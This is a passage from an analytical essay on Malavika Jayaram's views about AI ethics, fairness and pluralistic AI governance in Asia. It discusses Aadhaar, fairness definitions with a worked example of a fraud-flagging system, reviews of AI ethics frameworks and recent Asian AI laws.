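Welfare is one of the exceptions. Once someone has agreed to let the state use their data for one benefit, the state can use it for other benefits without asking again. The Act gives the example of a pregnant woman who signs up for maternity benefits, after which the government may check whether she qualifies for anything else. This could spare her a lot of paperwork, but Jayaram warned about this gradual widening of purposes, and welfare was the setting that worried her most.

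The Act also won't cover personal data that people have made public themselves, such as in a blog post, so it won't stop an AI company from training on that data. In Geneva, Kyung Sin Park argued for this kind of exemption because he wanted to stop a few companies from hoarding the data that AI needs. But the people who wrote the posts won't be able to use the Act to object to the training, and many of them wrote before they had any reason to think about AI.

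### Short cuts to development

Jayaram also spoke at a second Geneva session that day, on equity and social justice. Her name isn't in the captions of the Internet Governance Forum's *Making Artificial Intelligence Work for Equity and Social Justice* (2017), but it appears in Saez's press report, *Artificial Intelligence Is Changing Societies, But What Cost To Social Justice?* (2017).

Jayaram agreed with another speaker, the lawyer Mishi Choudhary, that "innovation trumps everything", and said she saw this a lot in Asia. Many Asian countries missed earlier stages of industrial development and hope AI will let them skip ahead. She understood the appeal. Examples raised at her workshops included software that identifies a rice disease from a farmer's photograph, and small insurance policies designed around natural disasters. These could be a real help in a village with no agricultural expert,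 but such a village also has nobody to notice when the software gets the disease wrong.

In the first session, Jayaram said that AI's effects on jobs might be very different in Asia, where informal and gig work is organised in completely different ways, but she didn't say how the effects would differ. One likely difference is that informal workers have no contract, so they can't claim notice or severance pay when software replaces them. Rules that protect workers through their employers wouldn't cover them.

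Jayaram's best point in the equity session was that society expects people who face discrimination to become digitally literate, but never asks platforms to design systems that work for the poorest. The Aadhaar scanners are a good example, since a labourer with worn fingerprints has to deal with a fault in someone else's design. Saudi Arabia had just made a robot called Sophia a citizen, which led Jayaram to ask whether some countries were giving robots rights that they denied to people.

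Jayaram didn't think AI would always make discrimination worse. Her students in Hong Kong had told her that shops, banks and nightclubs judged them by their looks, and that they might get fairer treatment online from a system that couldn't detect that they were Chinese. They could be right, but only if the system can't detect this, which becomes less likely as companies collect more data about everyone.

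Later in the session, a speaker who was almost certainly Jayaram proposed auditing systems that nobody can explain and putting the pressure on designers instead of users. An audit could catch the biased fraud software described above. The same speaker wondered whether systems that learn by playing against themselves, as DeepMind's had done with board games, might avoid the bias in human data. This is much less promising, because a board game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and there is nothing comparable for deciding who deserves a subsidy.

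### "Development" as an excuse

Kee told the first panel that in Malaysia "economic development" was basically shorthand for not talking about human rights. Malaysia had adopted biometric identity cards early, with weak privacy rules and few checks on the government. This is a serious problem for anyone who says AI ethics must fit the local context, because a government can reply that its context calls for fewer rights.

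India's government made almost exactly this argument when Attorney General K. K. Venugopal told the Supreme Court that privacy was an elitist concept and that it wasn't right to talk about it for such poor people, according to The Wire. The court still affirmed privacy as a fundamental right.

In her 2015 essay, Jayaram had already invented a "Society for the Rejection of Culturally Relativist Excuses". Whatever people think about privacy, she wrote, there is "no grey area when it comes to equality and equal treatment". This principle provides much of the test that was missing from her story about Japan preferring machines to immigrants. Local knowledge can reveal a harm that outsiders would overlook, but it can't excuse treating people unequally. She would have been harder to misread if she had said this in Geneva.

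The government can also defend Aadhaar on grounds of equality, since it says the scheme gets benefits to poor people who would otherwise lose them to corruption. To settle the argument, you would need to know how many people gain benefits through the scheme and how many lose them because of failed scans or missing papers. Jayaram gives good reasons to expect exclusion, but she doesn't count the people excluded.

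Jayaram has less of an answer to Park's worry about states that value AI mainly for growth. He pointed out that South Korea collects only about 25% of its national income in tax and has a thinner safety net than European countries, so workers who lose their jobs to AI would have less to fall back on. Jayaram shares his worry about growth at any cost, and her demand that designers carry more of the burden would make some systems fairer. But a fair system can still put people out of work, and she proposed nothing on tax, welfare or who keeps the profits. Park hoped for "data socialism", which would probably help small companies that want to compete with Google more than workers who lose their jobs.

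## How does she think AI should be governed, and how can Asian voices be heard?

Jayaram leaves countries free to differ on a great deal, even if equal treatment is the one thing no government may bargain away. This approach is usually called pluralistic governance, which means governing AI through several locally grounded sets of rules and values that can work together, instead of one universal model. She doesn't seem to have set it out as a theory, and the closest she came to arguing for it in Geneva was telling a story about fairness.

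### Twenty-one kinds of fairness

Marda had complained to the panel that people say nobody should deploy AI unless it is fair, when "we don't know what fair means". Jayaram responded by recounting tweets by a Princeton professor, whose name the Internet Governance Forum captioner missed. By her account, he said that lawyers are used to ideas like "fair" and "equitable" but computer scientists aren't, and that a conference had identified 21 standards of fairness and he couldn't program 21. Jayaram thought the problem was less intractable than he made it sound. Speaking as a lawyer, she said "we're used to" different jurisdictions, and to civil law and common law. She added that humanities scholars had objected that there are many internets too.

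The professor was almost certainly Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who helped define fairness in machine learning, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Researcher Who Would Teach Machines to Be Fair* (2023). His 2018 tutorial, *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics*, has the same number in its title, but in it he sounds more like Jayaram than like the professor in her story. He says the spread of definitions is "to be celebrated, not shunned", because technical considerations can't settle moral debates. His tweet may have been about a complaint common among his colleagues, or Jayaram may have simplified his view.

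The engineer faces a real difficulty either way. Suppose software checks 100 subsidy claims from each of two districts, and fraud is much more common in the first. The software catches 80% of the fraudulent claims in each district. It is also fair in one common sense, because 80% of the claims it flags in each district are fraudulent.

| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 50 | 10 |
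| Honest claims | 50 | 90 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 8 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 2 |
| Honest claimant's risk of a wrong flag | 20% | about 2% |

An honest person in the first district is nine times as likely to be falsely accused as one in the second. If officials decide that fairness means equal risk for honest people, they could raise the second district's risk to 20%, but the software would then have to flag 18 honest claims there. Only 8 of its 26 flags in that district would be right, so flags would no longer be equally reliable in both districts. Officials could lower the risk in the first district instead, but then the software would probably miss more fraud.

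Better programming can't remove the conflict entirely. If p is the share of claims that are fraudulent, v the share of flags that are right and c the share of fraud the software catches, an honest claimant's risk is

p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

If v and c are the same in both districts but p differs, the risk must differ too, unless the software never flags an honest claim.

The best-known real case is COMPAS, American software that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime. Harvard's *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a set of course notes, describes how the news organisation ProPublica found that the software's mistakes tended to favour white defendants over Black ones. COMPAS's owner replied that the software was equally accurate for both groups. The two sides were using different definitions of fairness.

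Jayaram's comparison with law addresses part of this. A Korean judge doesn't apply Indian law, and AI systems around the world don't all need to use the same definition of fairness. Engineers could program all 21 definitions, using each one in the places that chose it. So disagreement between countries is not a good reason to impose a single standard.

But the two districts in the example are in the same country, and looking at more jurisdictions won't settle for its officials which honest people should bear the mistakes. A court can also leave "fair" vague until it has heard the case, while engineers must give the software a rule before the first claim arrives. Law can still offer the engineer a procedure, in which a legislature votes, a judge rules and the loser can appeal. I think her comparison is strongest as a reason to take the choice away from engineers and give it to someone the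 public can challenge. Google's Jake Lucchi came close to asking for this in Geneva. He said it was an open question whether machine learning should be neutral or should actively correct existing bias, and whose job it was to decide.

Marda suggested, more practically, making AI "scrutable by design", with the strictest demands on uses such as the courts. She also wanted norms about which personal characteristics a system may not use. An audience member pointed out that software for countering violent extremism looks for such characteristics, and that states often hand this work to companies with weaker duties. Jayaram agreed that people may have different rights against a company than against the state.

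### The cookbook and the Japanese draft

Most of Jayaram's practical proposals were ways to bring more people into the discussion early. Besides the translations into Korean and Japanese, she announced an open call for case studies of AI in Asia. The policy "cookbook" would start with basic questions, such as whether to use AI at all, what it is good at and why the technology isn't ready yet. These are good questions for a ministry to ask before it buys a system.

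The Hub's overview of its AI work up to 2019 includes neither the cookbook nor the case studies. The closest thing to the promised essays on non-Western futures is *Drones and Dreams*, which is fiction. This is a serious gap in her case, because an official who agreed with everything she said in Geneva would still have had no instructions to follow.

She saw a better model in the draft research guidelines that Japan took to an international forum. By her account, the aim was for whatever the region did to already be part of international processes. This strategy differs from pluralism because Japan was trying to get its ideas into the common rules rather than asking for room to have its own.

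It may also be the more effective strategy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019, and these now influence policy in more than 70 countries, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026). It is hard to say how much of them came from the Japanese draft. Japan belongs to both the OECD and the G7, so a country like Myanmar can't easily copy its strategy.

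### Forums and committees

Earlier that week in Geneva, Jayaram had spoken at a session on AI and inclusion, which reported on a symposium in Rio de Janeiro the month before. She mostly summarized two keynotes. A computer scientist from Colombia had proposed four Ds: develop people's knowledge, decipher the models, de-identify the data and debias it. A humanities scholar had objected to treating inclusion as a target set from above. Jayaram's own conclusion was closer to the humanities scholar's view. She liked the idea that people should have a right of self-determination in how AI systems represent them.

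Some of the audience thought this missed the point. According to the Internet Governance Forum (2017) transcript, Parminder Singh asked how anyone could discuss inclusion "without mentioning the word regulation". He expected the public to have as little part in designing AI as it had in designing Facebook or Google. Another speaker from India said that bringing young people from the Global South into online markets wouldn't produce a Global South perspective. Earlier in the session, someone who worked on the IEEE's standards had said anyone could join for free and help write them. But members still need time, expertise and good English, and large companies can pay people who have all three to take part.

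In 2018 the Hub and the Berkman Klein Center brought 35 experts to Hong Kong, mainly from the United States and several Asia-Pacific countries. Partners included Tsinghua University's China Institute for Science and Technology Policy. The experts discussed national AI indices, ways to measure AI's social impact, and trust. Their most useful conclusion was to judge AI's influence by its impact rather than by market figures. An index of patents and investment will rank China near the top, but it won't show whether a labourer in Bihar received her rice. Their other conclusions were vaguer, such as the view that users, industry and government share responsibility for reducing risks.

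The most substantial of these events was FAT/Asia, held at the University of Hong Kong on 11 and 12 January 2019. FAT stands for fairness, accountability and transparency, and FAT* was already a leading annual conference for research on them. Digital Asia Hub called its event the first FAT/Asia conference and limited it to developments and research from the region.

The programme, Digital Asia Hub's *FAT/ASIA* (2019), lists eleven accepted papers, six of them from institutions in Asia. Noopur Raval spoke about caste as a category of data. A Western checklist can leave caste out, so a company might test its hiring software for bias by race and sex and never notice that the software had learned to infer caste from surnames. Sneha Jha discussed how language software performs worse when it has little data to learn from. Other papers covered accountability in Japan, AI ethics policy in Shanghai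 and the use of sentiment analysis in Indian criminal investigations. Rumman Chowdhury of Accenture and Payal Arora gave the keynotes, and Jayaram helped run a session that combined science fiction with mapping open problems in Asia.

She also had two roles closer to the drafting of rules. She sat on the IEEE initiative's executive committee and, according to her IAPP profile, belonged to an expert group that advised the OECD's "Going Digital" project. The IEEE's second draft included a chapter that drew on Buddhist, Ubuntu and Shinto ethics, which is the kind of change she wanted. But there is no evidence that she brought it about, or that any of her forums changed a particular document or policy. There is also no evidence linking her to the choice of Seoul for the 2022 meeting of FAT*, by then renamed FAccT.

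### Counting the frameworks

Two reviews can be used to check her claim that Asia is under-represented. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 AI ethics frameworks through lists of such documents, Google searches and references. They stopped collecting in April 2019, so their review covers almost exactly the period of Jayaram's argument. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, gathered 200 frameworks, starting from two public databases.

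| | Jobin and colleagues | Corrêa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | 84 | 200 |
| Languages | English, German, French, Italian, Greek | English, Portuguese, French, German, Spanish |
| United States | 20 | 58 |
| United Kingdom | 14 | 24 |
| Japan | 4 | 8 |
| China | 0 | 11 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| African countries | 0 | 1 |

India has more than a sixth of the world's people but only one framework in each review. Japan is better represented, with four in the earlier review, including the draft that Jayaram praised.

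The size of the gap is much less certain. Both teams left out anything that existed only in Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Hindi. Corrêa and colleagues suspect that this partly explains their low counts for China and India, since China published about 102,000 AI research papers in 2019 and the United States about 74,000. They also note that 17 of the African Union's 55 members have data protection or privacy laws, which a count of AI frameworks misses. So we can't fully tell from the reviews which countries wrote little and which wrote in languages the researchers couldn't read. But countries in the second group are also at a disadvantage if the people drafting international rules can't read what they wrote.

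Counting documents is also a poor way to learn whose ideas are in them. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* looks at which guidelines Chinese academics cite. Of the 110 papers that referred to any guidelines, more than half referred to European ones and only 28 to ones from the Chinese government. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics came up in 37 papers, more than any single Chinese government document. Jayaram had complained that old science fiction was shaping debates in places where it made little sense, and the Asimov finding supports her better than any evidence she offered in Geneva.

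### The same words with different meanings

It may not matter much who writes AI principles if everyone wants the same ones. Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of their 84 frameworks, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. In the later review, Asia's five most common principles are the same as Europe's and North America's, except that doing good and avoiding harm is more common than accountability, by 74% to 70%. That is a difference of about one document, because the review includes so few from Asia.

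The frameworks agree less than their shared principles suggest, because a framework can include a principle without saying much about what it requires. One document in the 2023 review treats fairness as giving everyone economic opportunities, and another treats it as not harming people unjustly. A loan system that rejects every poor applicant fails the first test, but a bank could argue that the system passes the second. Most of the documents hold developers responsible for their systems, while some extend responsibility to users or even to the algorithms.

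The disagreement can also occur within Asia, for example over privacy. Two papers from 2018 both count as endorsements of privacy, but as Corrêa and colleagues read them, a Chinese white paper accepts that AI may gather more information than people have consented to, while an Indian strategy paper calls for people to understand enough to consent properly.

These differences support pluralism, because a single list of principles would hide them. But they may not follow culture, since American companies and campaigners also disagree about fairness. The frameworks' omissions may matter more. Only 6 of the 84 include solidarity, which covers sharing AI's gains and protecting people who lose their jobs. Kyung Sin Park had a similar concern about South Korea.

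### Does a seat at the table change anything?

Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, later called the problem Singh objected to in Geneva the "paradox of participation". Institutions can include more people while the harms continue, because the same institutions still control the money, the agenda and the final decision. For example, a standards body could invite three experts from Jakarta to comment on a finished draft and then change nothing.

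Png still wants people from the Global South to take part. She wants them to challenge processes that exclude them, explain risks that outsiders misread and develop other ways of governing. She also names Digital Asia Hub among the groups already working on AI's harms. Jayaram's forums were good at explaining risks, and the paper on caste shows why that matters. The forums did much less to shift power, and most of their known funders were American or German.

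It is also unclear whom anyone included in these discussions would represent. For *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) interviewed 20 people who work on AI ethics and global politics. An Ethiopian researcher described a panel where the moderator kept asking him about AI regulation "in Africa", as if its more than 50 countries had one policy. A South African said that China and her country both use the label "Global South", but "their Global South and our Global South is not the same". A Black Brazilian thought that in some cases the term would stand for white elites in São Paulo.

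All the interviews were in English, and none of the participants worked in East or Southeast Asia, so this is weak evidence about the people at Jayaram's events. But the problem does apply to her work, because the United Nations' definition of the Global South leaves out Japan and South Korea, where she held two of her three AI in Asia workshops. "Majority world" has the same weakness, and one interviewee said mainly scholars who have moved to the Global North use it.

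Radiya-Dixit and Christin recommend naming the specific community and building local sources of funding. Local funding may be harder to build but more important, because it could address problems that conference invitations wouldn't. One interviewee described researchers in Mali who were building translation software with their own communities and failed to get a grant meant for such groups, while a researcher from London got money to go there and collect the data.

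### Asia's own rules

Governments have since moved some way towards pluralism, though there is no evidence that they got the idea from Jayaram. Researchers at Cambridge analysed 327 policy documents and press releases from two Asian and Pacific blocs (APEC and ASEAN), the African Union and the G20. Their lead author, Aleksei Turobov, told the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) that good governance "doesn't require identical rules everywhere". He argues for "functional equivalence", meaning that a rule's effect matters more than its form. His examples are supervised trials in the Asia-Pacific, required safeguards for algorithms in Southeast Asia and more representative datasets in Africa.

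This comes closest to a developed version of Jayaram's position, but the examples don't really serve the same purpose. A representative dataset may make a system more accurate for Nigerians, but it gives them no way to challenge a decision. *Pragmatic pluralism* (2025), from the Bennett School of Public Policy, also presents the documents as a "third path" taken by a global majority with 62% of the world's economy. But the United States and China both belong to APEC and the G20, so it is hard to see how that path avoids them.

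In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first of the global AI summits to take place in the Global South. Hosting gave an Asian government influence over the agenda, which is more than speaking on a panel, but the summit produced no binding rules.

National laws matter more, and Asian countries now have several. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, sets extra duties for high-impact systems and requires telling people when they are dealing with generative AI. Japan's 2025 law promotes AI and has no fines. Vietnam's law, in effect since March 2026, sorts systems by risk. *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2026) lists China among the six jurisdictions that have introduced the most AI laws, and also covers South Korea.

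The three Asian countries have made different choices, as pluralistic governance requires, but those choices don't necessarily express local values. The European Union also sorts systems by risk, and Japan's light regulation looks a lot like the growth-first policy that worried Park. Pluralistic governance also requires the countries' rules to work together. A start-up in Hanoi that wants to sell diagnostic software to a hospital in Seoul has to satisfy two laws, and it may have to do much of the work twice unless the two governments agree to accept each other's checks.
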